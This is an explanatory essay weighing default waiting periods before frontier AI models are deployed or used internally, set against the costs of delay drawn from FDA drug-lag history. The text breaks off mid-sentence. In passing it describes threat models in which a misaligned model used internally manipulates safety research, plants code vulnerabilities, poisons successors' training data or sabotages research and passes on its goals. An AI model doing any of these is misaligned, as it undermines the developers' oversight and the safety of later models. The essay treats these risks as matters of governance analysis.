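# Waiting by default before deploying frontier AI: would it correct action bias, and what would the delay cost?

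## What a waiting rule is and which decisions it would govern

A default-to-wait rule keeps a newly trained AI model on hold until a stated condition for using or releasing it is met. The condition may be as simple as the passing of a fixed number of days. Proposals of this kind concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models at great expense and want to deploy them soon afterwards. One argument for such a rule is that people in charge of powerful tools tend to act too soon, as doctors sometimes do when they treat a problem they should have left alone. The main argument against it is that delaying the use of a model means losing benefits and leaving some harms unprevented.

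### Five decisions, and which of them a developer can undo

A developer releasing a model makes at least five decisions, often on different dates, and a waiting rule could apply to any of them.

1. **Starting the next training run.** Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning follows: the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well.
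2. **Internal deployment.** The company's own staff use the model, including to build its successor.
3. **Limited access.** Selected outsiders use the model before everyone else.
4. **Public release.** Customers or the public use the model over the internet, while the model itself stays on computers that the company controls.
5. **Release of the weights.** The company publishes the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model.

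Anthropic's delays in late 2026 illustrate that these decisions are separate, since each delay could have happened without the others. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors, pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

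A developer can call off a training run and lose little except computing time, unless someone steals the model's weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025, notes that merely possessing a hazardous model is risky if the company cannot prevent such theft.

Internal deployment is harder to classify. A company can cut off its staff's access to a model in an afternoon, but that does not undo what the model has already done. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could manipulate safety research, leave exploitable holes in code or poison its successors' training data. Staff may not know that there is any damage to repair. Companies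 also have a strong reason not to wait. The same paper cites Anthropic's report of a mean fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used its Mythos Preview model.

Which models a waiting rule covers depends partly on how it defines internal deployment. Some researchers count only systems that the developer keeps exclusively for itself. Charnock and colleagues count any model whose work materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Their definition suits a waiting rule better because, under the exclusive one, a company could take a model outside the rule by offering it to a few customers.

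Limited access and public release can be reversed, but only for future use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a developer hosting a model can revoke access, tighten safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy called withdrawing a model "de-deploying" it and included the possibility of replacing it with a less capable one. An attacker still keeps whatever they obtained before the developer acted. Limited access keeps the number of possible attackers small and lets the developer learn how the model performs in use, which is why Microsoft's policy describes sharing some models with trusted users first.

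The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that existing copies of published weights cannot be rolled back wholesale, whereas the host of a closed model can send a fix to every user at once. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and share the result, all without the developer's knowledge. Publishing weights also allows private use and independent auditing, and reduces dependence on a few suppliers. The *MAIAM* paper lists these benefits but argues that the most capable systems should stay closed. The decision whether to publish weights also arises for capable models. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release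 Risk Management*, 2026).

If permanence were all that mattered, a waiting rule would be strictest for the release of weights, then for internal deployment, and then for public release, which gets most of the attention.

Existing texts do not settle which decisions a rule on "deployment" covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids the ambiguity by requiring developers to describe how they review their safeguards when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Nine of the twelve company policies in the December 2025 comparison included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Under the policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, weak protection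 against misuse restricts deployment, and weak protection against theft pauses further development.

### Action bias, omission bias and the power of a default

Action bias, which medical writers also call commission bias, is a tendency to act when doing nothing would give a better expected result. For example, a driver leaves a slow queue for side streets, arrives later than if they had stayed, and feels better for having done something. *Making Sense of Action Bias in Higher Education* (Jeremiah and Radics, 2025) uses a looser definition, a preference for action even when action may not be warranted. It gives the example of students who started inventing ways to reach high supermarket shelves before asking whether the shelves were a problem worth solving. The stricter definition is more useful here because speed alone is not evidence of bias, and Jeremiah and Radics acknowledge that the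 urge to act can help in an emergency. Showing action bias in an AI company would require showing that waiting had the better expected result.

Omission bias, which opposes action bias, is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. A parent may refuse a vaccine with a tiny risk and accept a larger risk from the disease, because they would feel that they had caused any injury from the vaccine.

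A rule that favours waiting encourages delay whichever way the decision-maker is already biased. It would correct a developer who is too eager to deploy, but would make matters worse when a regulator already fears blame for acting more than blame for standing by.

The rule does this by setting the default, which is what happens unless someone decides otherwise. Suppose everyone agrees that a company should release a model when the chance of serious harm is below 1 percent and hold it when the chance is above 10 percent (the figures are only for illustration). The default makes no difference when the evidence puts the chance clearly outside that range. But when the tests leave it somewhere in between, neither the people who want to release the model nor the people who want to hold it can make their case. The same model with the same test results is then released if release is the default and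 held if waiting is. Criminal courts work in a similar way. The law puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, so the accused goes free when the evidence is inconclusive.

The inconclusive range may be wide for frontier models, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. OpenAI acknowledges this in its safety policy, which treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do.

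### Waiting periods, conditions and evidence-triggered holds

A waiting period is a default-to-wait rule that requires a fixed number of days to pass. Other default-to-wait rules set conditions related to safety. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. xAI's 2025 policy set a numerical threshold, allowing deployment only if a model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

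An evidence-triggered hold reverses the default. The model goes ahead on schedule unless a test or an incident gives a stated reason to stop.

These rules differ in what happens if the safety team runs no tests. Under a waiting period, the developer can release the model once the period ends. Under a condition of substance, the developer cannot release it. Under an evidence-triggered hold, the developer can release it on schedule because nobody has found a reason to stop it.

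Actual policies often mix the types. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows external deployment only after a governance body finds that the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, is adequate. This condition of substance applies only to the dangerous capability levels that a model has reached, so a capability that the tests miss doesn't trigger it. Magic, a company that builds coding models, partly addressed this gap by promising to halt development if its models crossed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready.

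### Two ways to be wrong

Under any rule, the developer can make a mistake either by deploying a model that is too dangerous to deploy or by holding back one that is not.

| | The model is too dangerous | The model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer deploys it** | Error: deployed what it should have held | Correct |
| **The developer holds it** | Correct | Error: held what it should have deployed |

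When the decision is due, nobody knows for certain which column a model belongs in. A rule that only makes developers more cautious therefore leads them to wrongly deploy fewer models but wrongly hold back more. Waiting can reduce both errors, but only if someone learns something in the meantime that helps sort the models. Economists call this benefit option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

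The two errors also differ in how easy it is to identify the victims and assign blame. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the affected patients are known, there is an investigation, and people can blame the company that released the model. If a company holds back for three months a model that would have sped up the search for a drug, some people die who would have lived. Their deaths are recorded as caused by the disease, and nobody can tell which patients the model would have saved. Critics of drug regulators have complained for decades that an official who approves a harmful drug can expect a public inquiry, while one who delays a good drug can expect few consequences.

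The contrast has exceptions that matter for AI. A company that holds a model back sees the sales it loses, even if it never sees the lives lost, so it may lean the opposite way from a regulator. Some victims of delay would be traceable, such as a business hacked through a flaw that the withheld model would have found. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei counts AI systems among the best tools for defence against careless or malicious AI. A mistaken internal deployment might have no visible victims for a long time, because outsiders see little of what models do inside the companies.

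### What doctors mean by waiting

Medicine has names for several kinds of restraint. In watchful waiting, doctor and patient delay treatment unless symptoms appear or worsen, as with a small, painless hernia. Active surveillance also delays treatment, but it is stricter because the doctor tests on a schedule and treats if the tests show set findings. Many men with low-risk prostate cancer, for example, have regular blood tests and repeat biopsies instead of immediate surgery. A second opinion is a review by a doctor who did not make the first recommendation.

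The comparison with AI is an argument by analogy, and evidence about patients cannot show how AI companies behave. In both fields, someone has to decide under uncertainty about a step that may be hard to reverse. But a doctor can learn by watching a disease develop, while a model sitting on a server does not change, so a company learns nothing new about it just by waiting. Active surveillance is therefore the closer parallel, and it requires tests and triggers that a bare waiting period lacks. The nearest thing to a second opinion is outside assessment of the sort that Anthropic agreed to in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Consent also differs, because a patient chooses to wait and lives with the result, whereas a developer's choice largely affects people who had no say in it.

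### Three positions and what divides them

Under a rule of waiting by default, a model stays on hold until it meets a stated condition. Under release by default, a developer may deploy a model unless someone else shows that it is too dangerous. A third rule would hold a model only on evidence of danger. The developer would commit in advance to tests and to the results that would stop deployment, and would otherwise release the model on schedule. The last two rules both allow release when the evidence is unclear, but the third makes the developer responsible for looking for danger.

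Six questions divide the three camps:

- Is haste in deploying AI a bias at all, or a sensible response to competitors?
- Do defaults and second opinions actually change what people decide?
- When has waiting been better for patients, and when has it been worse?
- How much can anyone learn about a model during a wait?
- How should one count the costs of delay, given that most of the people who bear them will never know it?
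- What does a wait achieve if other developers do not wait?

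## The case for waiting by default

In late 2026, most advocates of a default-to-wait rule worried more about developers using a new model to build the next one than about its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explained that a developer's own use of a powerful model can already pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, so a safety check just before public release comes too late. This concern has become more pressing as AI has taken on more AI research. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

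Companies call this process, in which AI models help improve the next generation of models, recursive self-improvement. Amodei includes a wide range of activities in it. The most mundane is a model writing code that filters training data, which has gone on for years. At the other extreme, a model builds its successor, which builds its own, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. He uses a waiting period to separate the two extremes.

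### Sixty to ninety days before a model may help build its successor

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow capability gains so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles, the fourth of which is the waiting period. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to make future frontier models more capable for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and criticises Amodei for being unwilling to wait that long unless competitors do the same.

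Amodei considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction without shutting the reactor down.

The rule only stops a company from using its new model to help develop the next one. On day 20 of a 60-day wait, for example, the company's researchers could not use the new model to design a better training method for its successor, but they could keep doing that work themselves with the help of the older models they already had. The company could also sell the new model, use it for customer service, or start training the next model without its help.

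In Anthropic's own trial, safety and security staff may use the new model from the first day, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The line is hardest to draw for this exception, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean (2026) faced the same problem when they proposed a limit on research computing in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their limit covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit they cannot define the category crisply. Under a looser definition, a company could relabel much of its research as safety work and continue it.

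Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of the same kind. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. It also reports that METR first received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks actively evaluating it. Anthropic's 14-day trial would include ten business days, so it would end halfway through a 20-business-day evaluation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time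 for the evaluation and some repairs afterwards.

Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly little. If six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and all progress stops during each wait, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. A 60-day wait may not add much delay either. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research carries on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. These critics want more delay, and Häggström would have Anthropic abandon the project altogether.

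Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and states to be free to go further in most areas, which would presumably let a state require a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this proposal but calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry woefully inadequate.

### A fingerprint, an auditor and X days of testing

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that an outsider could check. The rule applies to checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saves during training.

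1. A legislature sets a minimum wait of X calendar days. X starts at 10 and may rise to 90.
2. The developer keeps saving checkpoints during training and sends an auditor a hash of each one it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights.
3. For the next X days, the developer may use that checkpoint internally for safety testing and nothing else.
4. When the X days are over, the developer may use that checkpoint more widely inside the company.

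If the developer changes the weights after filing, their fingerprint will no longer match the one on file, so nobody can file a mild early version and then deploy a stronger one in its place.

Training can continue during the wait. With a ten-day wait, a developer that files one checkpoint on 1 March and a further-trained one on 8 March could use the first from 11 March and the second from 18 March. Wang decided against blocking further training as well, because developers would offer fewer checkpoints for testing if each one meant losing training time, and because they would keep finding better training methods during the delay and then apply them all at once. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up a software overhang and adds that other countries could steal the unused methods.

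Wang's rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This baseline prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by advancing in small steps, because the steps add up until the total triggers it. A developer that wrongly claims its model is not covered would face a penalty, which Wang does not specify. Models below a fixed level of capability are exempt.

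The one exception is for emergencies. If a model is doing harm, for instance, and its developer has a newly corrected version that could stop the harm, the auditor can authorise early use of that one named checkpoint, but only to deal with that incident. The legislature or a standards body must then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time.

Amodei's rule would let a company's lawyers, accountants and security engineers use a new model immediately, while Wang's would make them all wait. Wang's rule would be a greater burden on the company, but it would spare the auditor from judging whether research is about safety or capability. During the wait, the auditor would only have to check whether the model is being used for anything other than testing.

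### Starting the clock at public release

Neither rule requires a developer ever to release its model to the public, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks is a mistake. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) supports Amodei's waiting period but would bar companies from using a model to build its successor while the model is secret and for at least the first 90 days of public use.

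Patel wants companies to take the time to build safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons before they release a model, and does not ask them to release every model. The public version could even refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own models while American companies waited. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use its restricted model Mythos for internal research only if Fable, its public counterpart, were also available.

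The amendment rests on comparing the risk of releasing a model with the risk of using it to build the next one. Some people argue that the best internal models are already too dangerous to release, because a determined user will eventually get past the safeguards. Patel replies that a company with such a model has even less justification for letting it build its successor. Monitoring that cannot catch a customer making a bioweapon cannot be relied on to catch a swarm of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

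This reply works better for some dangers than for others. A model that will explain how to make a pathogen is much more dangerous in public than among a few hundred vetted employees, so a company could sensibly keep it internal. But if the worry is that the model itself has goals its developers did not intend, vetting the staff does not help, and Patel's comparison holds. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found the essay persuasive overall but doubted that 90 days of public use without incident would show that a model is safe to use for work on its successor. Customers and AI researchers ask for different things, and a model might behave well for one group and badly for the other.

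Patel also expects companies to increasingly keep their best work to themselves. Releasing a model takes legal work, misuse filters, interfaces and arrangements with cloud partners, which slows research. He cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, which estimated that Anthropic's own staff account for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. A company may eventually stop releasing its best models if each release earns little compared with what it hopes to gain by reaching superintelligence first. Patel's rule would give it a reason to keep releasing them.

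Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026), proposes a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Using data from METR's report on Anthropic, Brinton calculated that between late February and late September, the company's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on a capability index. The rule sets no waiting period. A company could use a model to develop its successor on the day of its release, so any delay would come from the time needed to prepare the release. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow development enough by itself.

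Both rules address a weakness in any wait that covers only public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, warns against such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the developer keeps improving its models in private while everyone else sees only the old ones.

### Nine months, or a limit on research computing

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, would wait much longer than Amodei. In August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

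- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing for serving customers (for example, 70 percent) and for published safety work (for example, 25 percent)
- a cap on the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

Under the third option, the lag, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, for example, they would be working with models from March or before. The group argues that this would stretch out the period of rapid AI-driven progress and postpone the point at which a model doing AI research could sabotage that research or pass its own goals to the next model.

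| Proposal | What the company must delay | When the clock starts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Using the model to improve future models' capabilities | End of training | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's trial | The same | End of training | 14 days |
| Wang | All internal use except safety testing | Filing of the fingerprint | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Patel | Using the model to build its successor | Public release | At least 90 days |
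| Brinton | Using the model for internal research | No clock | Until public release |
| Lifland and colleagues | Using the model to automate AI research | End of training | About nine months |

The group's members are not sure that a lag is the best tool. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean compared it with a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. They judged caps "similarly good or slightly better" but said they might well change their minds. A cap slows progress immediately, while a lag does more in the long run and has structural benefits that a cap lacks. Leaving politics aside, they would use both. Since they think the two are close, they would push for whichever proved significantly more feasible.

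A simple model of research shows why a cap takes effect so quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a company halves its research computing and nothing else changes, progress falls to 0.5^0.45 of its former speed, or about 73 percent. A lag that restricts which models the company uses would have to remove more than 40 percent of its effective labour, which includes the work of both people and AI models, to slow it equally. A lag that takes away only a slightly better assistant does much less. Tadepalli also argues that growth in research computing explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's report allowed, which is a further reason to limit computing.

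Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI-driven progress, by about a year. In their example of how a company might now divide its computing, 64 percent goes to improving capabilities.

A nine-month lag should matter more as progress speeds up, because the newest models will then be much stronger than those from nine months earlier. The lag also keeps the newest model from working on its successor. Under a cap, the newest model can still do that work with whatever computing the company has left.

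Lifland argues that enforcing a lag would need much the same checks on computing as enforcing a cap, even though a lag only sets dates. Auditors would have to make sure that no internal work runs on a restricted model and that no data centre is hidden from them. They would also have to watch for a company that uses a public version of its own model, or a competitor's, for its research.

### What a fixed wait is supposed to achieve

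Under an evidence-triggered hold, somebody has to stop a deployment that is about to go ahead. That person may have only ambiguous test results to point to, while colleagues are waiting to use the model and investors are expecting revenue. With a fixed wait, nobody needs the courage to do this, because the model is already on hold and anyone who wants to use it early has to break a rule. This would help whether the haste came from action bias or from commercial pressure, the cause that proponents such as Patel stress.

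Under Amodei's rule and Wang's, someone must still make the difficult judgement of whether a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a company in a hurry will want the answer to be no. The nine-month lag largely avoids this problem because it depends on a model's age.

A fixed wait could also apply equally to all companies under the same law. Lifland contrasts unconditional limits, which apply all the time, with limits that depend on something like a risk assessment. A conditional limit might slow one company but not its competitor, or slow a company one week but not the next.

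Anthropic's conduct suggests why it matters that a wait apply to every company. Amodei recommends that all companies wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days on its own. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Häggström rejects this reasoning and holds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any delay available, whatever its competitors do. A legally required wait would make this disagreement less important among American companies, though it would not bind companies in China.

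Finally, proponents expect some faults to take time to appear. Wang's examples are problems with many AI agents working together, problems in long tasks, and problems involving a model's memory of earlier work. A ten-day test cannot show how a model behaves in the third week of a project. As models take on longer projects, a fixed testing period covers less of what they do, so Wang would consider raising X over time.

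### The objection that a calendar does not measure safety

Anthropic could do no testing on a new model during its 14-day wait and still keep its promise. Another company might thoroughly test a harmless model in five days and then have to leave it idle for the rest of the period. Critics can therefore argue that a fixed wait does too little about dangerous models and delays safe ones longer than necessary.

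One reply is that the wait has a different purpose. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, separates slowing AI down from making each model meet a safety standard, and points out that a person could support either without the other. On this view, delay largely benefits people outside the company, even if the developer learns nothing during it. People who defend computer networks get time to deal with one model's hacking abilities before an openly available equivalent appears. Legislators get a better chance of passing a bill before the models it describes are out of date.

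Another reply is that the alternatives are harder to run. Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month. But assessors would have to estimate that chance because it can't be measured directly, and Lifland and colleagues warn that such a subjective system could fail under an incompetent or malicious government. A waiting rule would rely on the date a developer filed a fingerprint, which leaves much less room for dispute.

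These replies are reasonable, but they concede that waiting does not in itself make a model safe, and that the value of the wait depends on how people use it. Larsen and Dean say of their own proposal that the year a cap might gain would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should spend it setting up stronger rules. Wang's rule sets aside the days for testing, but its central condition is still only that enough days have passed. Amodei's outline would also let government testers or licensed private ones block both public release and internal training, so a company whose model had failed their tests could not simply wait for the 60 days to run out.

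## The case for releasing by default

Supporters of release by default would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop a model, and they can hold this view while accepting that AI can cause harm. Their main argument is that waiting also harms people, though mostly in ways that go unseen, and that officials who are blamed only for visible harm will delay too long.

Most people who make this argument about AI are objecting to approval rules, under which a model can't be released until an official approves it. They draw on decades of experience with medicines, and critics of nuclear licensing make a similar complaint. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is a much milder rule, and the history is weaker evidence against it than it first seems.

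### Opponents of an "FDA for AI"

American law bars companies from selling a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering similar treatment for AI models (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The month before, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an approval system in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

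The technology industry and others in the White House resisted Hassett's idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. President Trump withdrew one draft order that, in words quoted by the Hoover Institution, "could've been a blocker" to American AI development. On 2 June he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which states that its section on frontier models should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The order instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

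In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States would not let anyone stifle the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, says he opposed "robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) says he opposed "globalist regulation". Someone who opposes only globalist regulation could still accept strict American rules, so the June order is better evidence of the administration's position.

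David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises the president, distinguishes between a company choosing to wait and a rule requiring it to wait. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption and for an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for harm their products cause.

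On that view, Anthropic did nothing wrong when it postponed pre-training its next model in November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was not reacting to any particular incident, and that it moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to work that included alignment. Release by default allows a cautious company to delay like this, but also allows its competitors to continue.

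*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) offers Mythos as proof that companies can police themselves, since Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and restricted access without being ordered to. Lyons expects lawsuits to strengthen companies' incentive to do this and to show, case by case, which uses of AI cause injury. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the victim has to trace it to the company. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the kind of disaster that most worries advocates of waiting.

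Lyons also doubts that a government could certify a model as safe. A drug has fixed chemical properties, whereas a model responds to a nearly unlimited range of requests, and its own developers cannot predict all its failures. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a safety certificate, but it does not justify releasing the model, because it would also prevent a critic from proving that the model is too dangerous.

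### Victims nobody can name

The newsletter Out of Control answered Hassett in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, continuing an argument that Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made in 2023 against an "FDA for algorithms". Its main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and several heart conditions. It says the FDA approved one of them, propranolol, three years after Europeans could get it, and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure. It also says such delays cause thousands of deaths a year, an "invisible graveyard", but attributes the estimate only to unnamed experts.

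The history of beta blockers also includes the opposite error. British doctors began prescribing one called practolol in 1970. Within a few years they had linked it to severe damage to the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. The FDA had not approved practolol, so most Americans avoided these injuries. It is hard to identify the people this caution protected, just as it is hard to identify those who die because a drug is delayed.

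Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, supported the complaint that officials face inquiries only over harmful approvals. He told Congress that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count. Officials who face this kind of scrutiny have a reason to delay approval even without omission bias.

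However, people harmed by delay can protest publicly. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists gathered outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments for AIDS, and the agency later created faster routes to approval. These patients knew they had a fatal disease and which drugs they were waiting for. Someone whose cancer an unreleased AI model would have caught early would not know that they were ill or that the model could help them.

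*Out of Control* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because one model can help with diagnosis, drug discovery, fraud detection and computer security at once. However, Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) quotes a forecast by the policy analyst Dean Ball that AI will speed up drug discovery but that the FDA's backlog will keep the new drugs from American patients. If Ball is right, a drug candidate that arrives 60 days late would have had to wait at the FDA anyway, so delaying the model will cause few deaths until the FDA clears its backlog.

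The argument is more immediate in computer security, where attackers do not wait. SC Media's *The deferral trap* summarises a paper by David Mussington, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, who argues that institutions wrongly treat restraint as safe because they assume conditions will stay the same while they wait. Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, already has access to American infrastructure networks. With each month of delay, attackers improve their methods and defenders miss the chance to learn how to use and supervise AI.

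Mussington addresses institutions deciding whether to adopt AI, and he wants them to adopt it with human authority over important decisions and records that auditors can check. His argument applies indirectly to developers, since a water company cannot adopt an unreleased model. It therefore counts against waiting before public release, but much less against Amodei's rule, which would let a developer sell the model to the water company on the first day.

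Delaying public release need not leave defenders exposed. Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos to strengthen their defences, and *Out of Control* also says that defenders should get powerful models early. Releasing a model to everyone on the same day would help attackers too.

### The drug lag

The argument about unseen victims stems largely from a 1962 change in American drug law. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company submitted evidence that its new drug was safe and could sell it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA could extend the wait to 180 days.

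In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, received an application for a sedative called thalidomide. She found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period after which approval was automatic. Before she was satisfied, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children had been born with them. Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval, so that a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. It also required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

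The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effects of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced more than 40 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before) a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman estimated how drug introductions had varied with market size before 1962. That relationship did not predict such a fall.

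Peltzman tested whether the missing drugs were mostly useless ones. He reasoned that doctors who found a new drug disappointing would prescribe it less, so if the law had screened out bad drugs, the remaining new ones should have sold better. He found little sign of this in sales. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

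Critics disputed each step. Doctors may keep prescribing a useless drug for years because many patients recover whatever they take, so sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing medicine the same weight as a breakthrough, and the FDA's defenders argued that important new drugs had declined much less. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. The paper still blamed regulation for part of the American decline, but the British figures suggest that much of it had other causes.

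Later evidence gives Peltzman's side some support. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But that same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, so a deadline that ends needless delay can also rush reviewers who have found something worth checking.

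### Weighing the two errors

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat worked out how strict a drug regulator should be in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). By the usual standard, a trial must be designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Regulators apply roughly the same figure to very different diseases. The three researchers instead looked for the threshold that would do the least expected harm:

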